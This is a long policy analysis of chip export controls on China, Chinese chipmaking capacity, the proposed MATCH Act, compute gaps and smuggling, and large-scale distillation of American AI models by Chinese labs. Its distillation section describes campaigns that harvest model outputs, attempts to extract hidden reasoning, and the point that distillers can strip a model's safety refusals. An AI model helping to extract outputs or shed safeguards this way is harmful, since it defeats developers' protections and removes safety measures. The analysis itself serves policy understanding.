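ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, also makes most immersion machines, and Nikon of Japan makes the rest. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in deposition and etching, and the American company KLA leads in inspection. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the factory also etches vertical holes through thin memory chips, fills them with metal to make connections called through-silicon vias, and stacks the chips.

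### What the three governments restrict

The American rules cover listed machines, and also most other American equipment going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" starts at roughly the 16- or 14-nanometer generation. The Netherlands bars ASML from sending EUV machines to China, as TrendForce notes, and ASML has never shipped one there. The Dutch government began restricting some DUV machines in 2023 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its control list that year.

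The three sets of rules differ most on maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that KLA, Lam and Applied Materials may not service machines in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may service even machines they can no longer sell there. Both companies keep full-time staff in Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts.

China could also get chips without owning the machines by ordering from a factory abroad. Huawei did this through an intermediary, and TSMC made a large stock of Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip package) before discovering the arrangement in late 2024. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security told chip factories to presume that any advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it comes from an approved designer or a trusted company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion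 transistors. The November 2026 rule on remote access further restricted Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories, according to Rhodium Group. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to run out of TSMC dies within nine months, after which Huawei's output would depend on SMIC.

### Which new chips would still need these machines?

Controls on chipmaking equipment work well as a hedge against new digital designs. Smaller transistors let a chip do more arithmetic per square millimeter and use less energy for each operation, whether the chip is a GPU or something built for a single model. A good design can't fully make up for a weak process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of Huawei's leading phone processor, which SMIC made on its newest process, N+3. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely than before,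 but the chip was still far less efficient than its foreign peers.

Equipment controls are a weaker hedge if older manufacturing processes are good enough. A buyer with cheap electricity can do the same arithmetic with more silicon and more power. A slower processor with fast memory may also generate text nearly as fast, in which case the important machines are those that make and stack memory. American officials did not restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until December 2024, more than two years after the first equipment rules. Equipment controls therefore also depend on a guess about which chips will matter, though a much broader one than a limit on operations per second.

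Analog hardware could escape more completely. In one common design, each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance G, and the chip applies an input as a voltage V. The current through a cell is V × G, and a shared wire adds up the currents from many cells:

total current = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + ...

An analog in-memory chip performs the basic step of matrix multiplication without fetching the weights. Electrical noise limits its precision more than transistor size does, so designers can use older factories. Optical chips calculate with light whose wavelength is over 1,000 nanometers. The channels that carry the light are hundreds of nanometers wide, so old DUV machines can print them easily. The present control lists were not written with the more difficult steps, such as attaching lasers, in mind.

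Brain-like chips have circuits that work only when a signal arrives. Most are digital and benefit from small transistors, as other digital chips do. Intel made one, Loihi 2, on a process that uses EUV.

Chinese companies are interested in some of these alternatives. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum* in the state-run Global Times, reports that computing inside memory and stacking chips in three dimensions dominated a Beijing conference in September 2026. But leading laboratories still train on digital chips. Analog and optical processors also need ordinary digital circuits to store data and convert signals, so China would still have part of the same problem. An AI method that needed little arithmetic on any hardware would be a bigger threat to the controls.

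### How much can China make with the machines it has?

The machines China has already bought last for many years, and it may not need many of them. If an immersion machine handles 200 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time, and each advanced wafer needs 35 passes, one machine can support about 3,300 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At that rate per machine, 60,000 wafers a month would take about 18 machines. A real factory would need more, and makers of memory and older chips want the same machines. But ASML got nearly a third of its 2025 revenue from China, according to a figure Stanciuc cites, which suggests that it sold dozens of DUV machines there that year. A ban on new sales therefore limits growth more than current production. Stopping current production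 would require a ban on parts and maintenance.

SMIC's weaker process hurts large chips the most. If defects land on a wafer at random, the share of chips without one is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the chip's area. The table compares a good process with a poor one. The defect rates are illustrative, since SMIC doesn't publish its own.

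| Chip area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² (phone processor) | 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 3 cm² | 74 percent | 22 percent |
| 6 cm² (large AI chip) | 55 percent | 5 percent |

A phone processor can thus be profitable on a process with too many defects for a large AI chip. Real yields of AI chips are higher than this because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. Smaller dies help even more. A factory that makes 3 cm² dies, tests them and joins good ones in pairs can use 22 percent of its silicon instead of 5 percent.

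Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two dies in this way, although each is large. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes a possible Chinese strategy in which chipmakers use such packaging and SMIC doubles its wafer output. Huawei also compensates by linking more chips, with 384 of the 910Cs in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's system. This uses more electricity and creates more traffic between chips, and every package still needs fast memory.

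### Ascend output and the shortage of memory

Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to produce as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. That figure includes dies in inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* adds that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 finished 910C chips that year, roughly double the number in 2025.

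Wafer supply alone shouldn't stop Huawei from reaching that target. A wafer has room for about 80 Ascend dies of about 650 square millimeters each. If one die in three worked, 1.6 million good dies would take about 5,000 wafers a month, and if one in ten worked, about 17,000. Both are far below SemiAnalysis' forecast for SMIC. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) nevertheless describes SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. Phone processors and other companies' chips may take up much of that capacity, or SemiAnalysis may have been too optimistic.

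Epoch AI considers HBM the binding limit on Huawei's production of AI compute. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and slower substitutes. With only Chinese-made HBM, the share could stay around 1 percent through 2028. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate of 5.3 percent for 2025, but it measured production capacity, so the two figures don't necessarily show a decline.

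Nvidia also keeps releasing faster chips. The 910C comes close to the H200, but the newer B300 does arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as the H200 at the same precision. Huawei plans a new Ascend every year through 2029, and it has moved the next-generation 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to Ma. Slow manufacturing makes that schedule harder to keep. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, so SMIC's engineers wait much longer than TSMC's to find out whether a change has worked.

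CXMT, which makes ordinary memory chips and is developing HBM, is China's main hope for memory. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei has announced its own HBM, made in partnership with CXMT. The first version, HiBL 1.0, transfers 1.6 terabytes a second, a third of the H200's bandwidth. Outsiders don't know how fast CXMT can increase production, but it started mass production of a new generation of ordinary memory in September 2026, which shows that it can still improve its factories under the controls. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM output to catch up with demand through 2030, after which the bottleneck would be SMIC's weaker process, which the equipment controls restrict along with HBM production.

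Assuming the other controls are strictly enforced, Rhodium Group projects that the American lead in computing power in 2030 will be 17-fold if these factories increase Chinese production slowly, but only fivefold if they increase it quickly.

### Can China replace the foreign machines?

ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level advanced chips require, though they may be slower and China couldn't quickly build enough of them. Chinese lithography is much further behind. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that a Shanghai company delivered China's first five immersion DUV machines for factory testing in July 2026. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

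Forecasts for a Chinese EUV machine differ by almost a decade. TrendForce (2025) summarizes a Reuters report that a Chinese team finished a prototype in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The government's target for making chips with it is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within the next decade.

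They may not be far apart, because making a first working chip is much easier than building a machine that a factory can run all day. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the startup Langdao Silex has shown a 15-watt light source and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts to enter volume production. Throughput rises roughly with power, so a machine with the Chinese source would process wafers at perhaps a fifteenth of the speed. That might be enough for a military program that needs only a few chips, but it would be too slow for an AI industry.

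### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) to close the gaps between the American, Dutch and Japanese rules. It would ban the sale and servicing of key machines anywhere in China, unless Chinese versions are as good as the market leader's and can meet 75 percent of demand. The list of banned machines must include all immersion DUV machines and the tools for through-silicon vias. The bill also named cryogenic etching tools, which cut very deep holes at low temperature, but a later amendment removed the blanket ban on them, according to Tom's Hardware. Factories that foreign companies already own in China would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

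The bill would separately cut off factories belonging to SMIC, CXMT, Huawei and several others, as well as Chinese toolmakers. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible 90-day extension. After that, the United States would impose its own controls on allied equipment with any American content.

One advantage of the MATCH Act over the current rules is that officials would have to review the equipment list every year, so they could add machines that became important for a new kind of chip. But the bill keeps the existing definition of an advanced factory, which suits digital processors and memory. That definition probably wouldn't cover a Chinese startup making optical chips on old equipment.

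The ban on servicing could have the largest effect. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the affected machines to stop working within a year, but it is skeptical because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could work for the factories directly. Spare parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, for example, and nobody knows whether the Chinese supplier RSLaser could provide enough good ones. If ASML's machines did fail, advanced Chinese chipmaking might stop for some years, according to ChinaTalk.

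The Dutch government told Politico that measures reaching beyond US borders are "unacceptable between partners". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the act on April 22, and by July Congress had moved to add it to the annual defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the defense bill's chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Days later, Senator Ruben Gallego said the act was too broad and might be delayed until the next year (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). A delay would give Chinese factories more time to stockpile machines and parts.

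### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Critics argue that the controls create the competitors they are meant to prevent. A Chinese factory that can't buy from ASML has to help domestic suppliers improve, whereas it would otherwise have little reason to test their unproven machines. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming for 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2028. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, on record revenue.

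But China wanted self-reliance long before the controls. Its 2015 industrial plan aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. Beijing has also restricted imports of the H200 when Washington was willing to sell it. Industry observers quoted in another Global Times article, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), call the replacement of foreign chips irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, the controls can't be the main cause of that replacement.

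Supporters' best evidence for equipment controls comes from lithography. Washington began pressing the Dutch to block EUV sales in 2018, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, and eight years later China still has no EUV machine that can make a chip. Chinese suppliers have done much better in etching and deposition, where Chinese factories could buy foreign tools for longer. The comparison is imperfect because EUV is also the hardest of these technologies to develop, but it is difficult to reconcile with the idea that blocking sales reliably leads to rapid Chinese progress.

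The objection is also weaker for machines than for chips. An imported H200 takes a sale from Huawei, whereas an imported lithography machine helps SMIC make more Ascends and gives Chinese engineers something to copy, as the EUV prototype's ASML parts show. The critics' argument is stronger over the long run, because the controls may leave China with weaker chips until 2030 but a stronger equipment industry in 2040. That is a good trade only if one expects the decisive years of AI to come soon rather than the competition to last for decades.

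## How far can training on another lab's outputs replace compute?

A Chinese laboratory can benefit from American chips without owning or renting any, by training its own model on an American model's answers. Engineers call this distillation. Most large AI companies use it, often to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026 American companies and agencies accused Chinese laboratories of using it to copy rivals' models on a very large scale.

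### From probabilities to written answers

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the original method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A large "teacher" network sorts images into categories. It gives each category k a score s, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of k = e^(s_k / T) / (sum of e^(s_j / T) over all categories j).

T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the teacher scores a photograph 10 for dog, 5 for wolf and 0 for car. At T = 1, dog gets a probability of more than 99 percent and the others get almost nothing. At T = 5, dog gets 67 percent, wolf 24 and car 9. A human label would be only "dog", but a smaller "student" network that learns to match the softened probabilities also learns that this dog looks more like a wolf than like a car. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) adds that two likely categories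 suggest an image near the boundary between them.

The student learns from both the labels and the teacher:

loss = (1 − w) × error on the labels + w × T² × error on the teacher's softened probabilities.

Here w sets how much weight the teacher gets. Raising the temperature T weakens the teacher's influence on the student by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies the teacher's term by T² to compensate.

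Companies that sell access to language models mostly send customers text, not the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. A competitor therefore collects the model's answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token, as in pretraining. The competitor's model learns less from each token than it would from the full probabilities. But if the answers include the original model's reasoning, the competitor's model can learn every step as well as the result.

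*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other uses of a teacher model, such as writing new practice problems, cleaning training data and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning (RL). Grading is especially valuable when no simple program can check the work. For example, it takes a capable model to judge whether a student has translated a large program into another coding language without breaking anything.

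### Why copying costs less than discovery

In reinforcement learning, a model has to find a good answer by trial and error before it can learn from it. Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts of 8,000 tokens each. It will generate about 8 million tokens for each success. With groups of 16 attempts, as in R1's training, more than 98 percent of the groups will contain no correct answer, and the student will learn nothing from them. A teacher model that can already solve the problem supplies a solution in 8,000 tokens, because its owner has already done the search.

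*DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained several smaller models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. It also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher model. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.6 percent of the problems on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for the reinforcement learning version, and scored higher on every other benchmark too.

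The distilled version probably also took much less compute to train. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that R1's fine-tuning data came to 6.4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-weight model once on that much text takes about 1.2 × 10^21 operations. If the RL run used 512 answers per step, as R1-Zero's did, and the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, it took about 10^22 operations, eight times as many. Several passes over the fine-tuning data would narrow the gap in operations. The gap would be wider in chip-hours, because chips do little arithmetic per hour while they generate the RL run's answers.

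*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) interprets the result as an exploration problem, in which small models can use good reasoning strategies but struggle to find them. That fits R1-Zero, which started from a far larger base model and learned to reason through RL without example solutions. A laboratory with a strong base model and enough chips therefore has less need to train on a teacher model's outputs.

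### What a student learns, and what it doesn't

A student that only imitates its teacher tends to copy the teacher's mistakes, but filtering out incorrect solutions helps. If the teacher solves a problem 60 percent of the time, four attempts will produce at least one correct solution 97 percent of the time, and a student trained only on correct solutions can become more reliable than the teacher on similar problems. But if the teacher never solves a problem, filtering leaves no solutions to train on. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its own experiment that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and larger RL runs.

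According to the *Guide*, distilled models can handle some unfamiliar kinds of problems, so they aren't just memorizing. How broadly their skills transfer is harder to establish. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on software engineering tests than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain the difference if coding skill is easier to copy, but so could a decision by Chinese companies to concentrate on work that customers will pay for.

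The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a distiller can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. A distiller who wants the model's answers has no use for its refusals and can drop them from the training data.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways to harvest its models' outputs despite its restrictions (Maldonado, *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*). The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, ThePrint, and Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026)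 later reported larger figures.

| Anthropic's announcement | Company | Exchanges attributed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba (April 22 to June 5) | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba (May to July) | 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | 23 million |

Anthropic based the February attributions on network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also found that MiniMax's activity fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders have seen only Anthropic's description of it, and Anthropic competes with all four companies.

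On September 8, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They claimed, for example, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They concluded from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, not a supplement to it.

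The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the first V3, released in December 2024, and the agencies' list of source models gives their criticism limited support. Of the twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and R1, at least eight, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after both Chinese models. DeepSeek could have used those only for later versions.

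On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort since early July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* reports that OpenAI linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they promised nothing specific, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown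 rivals* (2026).

The technique is standard and legal in itself. In Senate testimony, Helen Toner (2026) described the alleged conduct as a breach of the American companies' terms of service, a contractual violation. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that using commercial models this way has always been a gray area. He notes that xAI distilled from OpenAI, and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese models with public weights.

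### How much of the catching up does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' performance. CNAS explains that a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would require private data from several companies and a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS instead infers that distillation helps because skilled companies in a very competitive market wouldn't go to such lengths to do it for nothing. That inference is persuasive, but it gives little indication of how much distillation helps.

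The published volumes suggest that the answer differs between companies. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even a third of this would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude", but by its own figures a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. The three companies' shares were very unequal, with DeepSeek accounting for about 1 percent of the exchanges. If exchanges were of similar average length across companies, DeepSeek collected between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data, while MiniMax collected well over 100 billion. Anthropic could count only what it detected, and DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI. Still, these numbers make distillation a much better explanation for MiniMax's progress than for DeepSeek's.

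Other analysts credit efficiency. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Fortune that Chinese laboratories, because they had less compute, had found ways for a model to relate each piece of a text to the others with about a tenth of the calculations. This explanation is largely compatible with distillation. Needing fewer calculations helps explain why Chinese models cost so little to run on long texts, and distillation would help explain where they got particular skills.

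### What the student still has to pay for

Distillation replaces very little pretraining. Lambert's upper estimate of 400 billion tokens is less than 3 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The student model must already be good to make much use of a teacher's reasoning.

Distillation mainly spares a lab the search for good answers and some of the research behind that search, including the rival's failed experiments. American data centers also generate the answers, which, as CNAS points out, leaves Chinese chips free for other uses. A company that buys a million answers from an American model is in effect renting American chips through a service that hardware rules don't cover.

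Anthropic argues that distilling at this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, repeats the argument. The argument seems weak for the copying itself. Training a model of V3's size on 400 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10^22 operations, which DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could finish in about a day and a half. The argument is much stronger for building the base model beforehand, and for improving the student through RL and running it for customers afterward.

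A distiller also depends on other companies' decisions. It can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet or that a laboratory keeps for internal use. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a Qwen model partly on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

The results for mathematics may also be a poor guide to current uses. CNAS expects a teacher model's value as a grader to be quite different between tasks that take 10,000 tokens and tasks that take 10 million. A student model learning to work alone for days has to act, see the results and recover from its own mistakes, and a record of a teacher model succeeding smoothly contains few examples of recovery.

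### Chip denial and output protection

If distillation explains much of China's catching up, chip controls and the protection of model outputs depend on each other. A company that can't get American chips can still buy some of the results of American compute for the price of a subscription, unless those outputs are protected. Protecting them achieves less without chip controls, because a company that can't train on a stronger model's outputs can buy chips and use them to work out for itself what those outputs would have taught its model.

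The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much distillation matters. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, a tenfold compute lead came to a lag of about ten months. If distillation supplies a factor of two of that improvement, blocking it would leave a threefold gain and lengthen the lag to about fourteen months, with no change in the number of chips.

Supporters of the controls have an obvious reason to attribute rapid Chinese progress to distillation. Anthropic argues that people who don't know about the distillation wrongly take this progress as proof that the controls have failed. That may be right, but the argument makes the policy harder to test, since supporters can attribute any Chinese success to copying. If Chinese laboratories kept pace after losing access to the outputs of American models, that would be evidence against the explanation.

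The government began to act in spring 2026. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish distillers, and the next day the White House promised in a memorandum to help companies defend themselves, according to CNAS. In September the three agencies urged companies to share intelligence and to subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) had tested such a method on two sets of mathematics problems. With the teacher model's accuracy held equal, student models trained on its altered reasoning did significantly worse than those trained on ordinary output. A company that suspects the wrong customer risks selling it worse answers.

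To stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, companies have mostly tried to hide the models' reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models trained on another model's exact reasoning beat those trained on summaries of it in tests on coding and defensive security. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract that reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

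Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that most tests of such defenses stop too early, because a real competitor would go on to train the student with RL after distillation. In their experiments, once students had been through RL, approximate reasoning that anyone could obtain from existing services produced gains equal to those from the full hidden reasoning. OpenAI's students had only light RL, which may explain the different results. If more RL makes up for worse data, hiding the reasoning doesn't stop a distiller but does make it use more compute, which is hardest for a laboratory short of chips.

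### Early signs from the clampdown

By November 2026, Chinese laboratories faced tighter limits on access to both other labs' model outputs and overseas computing. Z.AI missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, that month, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said that a new rule on overseas data centers could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely.

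These are anonymous accounts of a few weeks' delay, and AI companies often miss their own deadlines. Z.AI also released a smaller model that November, GLM-5.4, and says a new design lets the model match others about three to four times its size. If so, Z.AI's engineers can still make progress without the larger model.

Distillers have also begun to switch which models they copy. Constantin reports that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes many Chinese developers doing the same. As long as one company's models are nearly as good as the best and easier to copy, its rivals' defenses do much less to limit distillation. A Chinese lab can also learn from American models indirectly, through another Chinese model that was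 trained on their outputs and has public weights.

The two restrictions tightened at almost the same time, so a general slowdown in 2027 wouldn't show which one had caused it, but comparing companies might. Moonshot trains on rented foreign computing power and is especially exposed to the November rule, while Z.AI has started to run its own data center on Chinese chips. If Z.AI slows down as much as Moonshot, the loss of teacher models is the more likely cause.

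## Have the controls created a compute gap, and has a capability gap followed?

By recent estimates, the United States has between five and ten times as much AI compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Critics of the controls take the short lag as a sign that chips matter less than officials assumed, while supporters attribute it to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. The arithmetic of catching up suggests that even so large a lead in compute would not produce a much longer lag, although both sides tend to assume it should have.

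### How large is the compute gap?

In December 2026, Rhodium Group put the gap at about six to one, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. The US total is based on where chips are located, and the Chinese total on who uses them. The comparison therefore leaves out American companies' data centers in Europe or the Persian Gulf, and it would count a chip in Virginia rented by a Chinese company on both sides.

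Counting compute by location gives a somewhat larger gap. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 and 3 percent of the world's. That implies China had about 9 percent of the world's compute, a gap of about eight to one. IFP has also compared the top five laboratories in each country and found a gap of about ten to one.

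Epoch AI counts chips in H100 equivalents based on their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. This understates China's capacity for generating text, which also depends on memory bandwidth. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restrictions, and they count as only 220,000 H100s. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so China must have received about 1.5 million of them. In memory bandwidth, those chips equal about 1.75 million H100s. If both countries' other chips have the same ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed as the H100, the gap in bandwidth was closer to five to one than to eight to one.

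### How much of the gap is due to the controls?

American companies would have more compute even without export controls, because they spend far more. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Brookings attributes the compute shortage at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as to the controls.

*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones. If American companies spend four times as much and get 1.6 times as much compute per dollar, they add 6.4 times as much compute, close to Rhodium's ratio. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that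 gap and the controls for the rest.

This split probably understates the effect of the controls, because they also reduce spending. Companies can't buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. Chinese buyers spent $18 billion on H20s in just over a year, so they had money for chips when they could get them. But Beijing's own import restrictions also reduce spending, and nobody has separated the two effects.

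Gregory Allen's point that chips denied to China go to other customers, mostly American ones, is still true. IFP reports that chips are so scarce that some buyers have offered double the usual price. The additional chips matter to American companies but have little effect on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. If chips equal to a million H100s had gone to China instead of the United States by the end of 2025, the ratio would have been about five to one instead of eight to one, almost entirely because China would have had more chips.

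### Smuggled chips

A smuggler has to obtain chips from a legitimate supply chain outside China and then find a buyer in China. Epoch AI made two estimates of the total smuggled, one based on each step.

The first estimate, equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, is the sum of the cases in indictments and press investigations. Two cases account for most of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through a company that sent servers on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

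Epoch AI then assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate it based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. After allowing for false or exaggerated reports, it got a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells, and got 700,000. The combined figure is 660,000, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because the detection rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

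Investigators who trace individual shipments find much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher estimate in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, writing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, that would be about 1.1 million H100s, or the equivalent of more if many of the chips are newer. Their estimate was published a year after the period Epoch AI's figure covers, so the two may well be compatible.

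Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the difference arises because Taiwan records the first country a server goes to, while China records the country where it was made, so a Taiwanese server resold from Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but in 2026 the average server arriving by way of Malaysia or Indonesia had a declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues estimate the traffic visible in these statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Customs values don't identify the chips inside the servers, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for so high an average.

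### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips legally. A Chinese company needed a license to buy H100s for a data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent out access to them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't include these rented chips.

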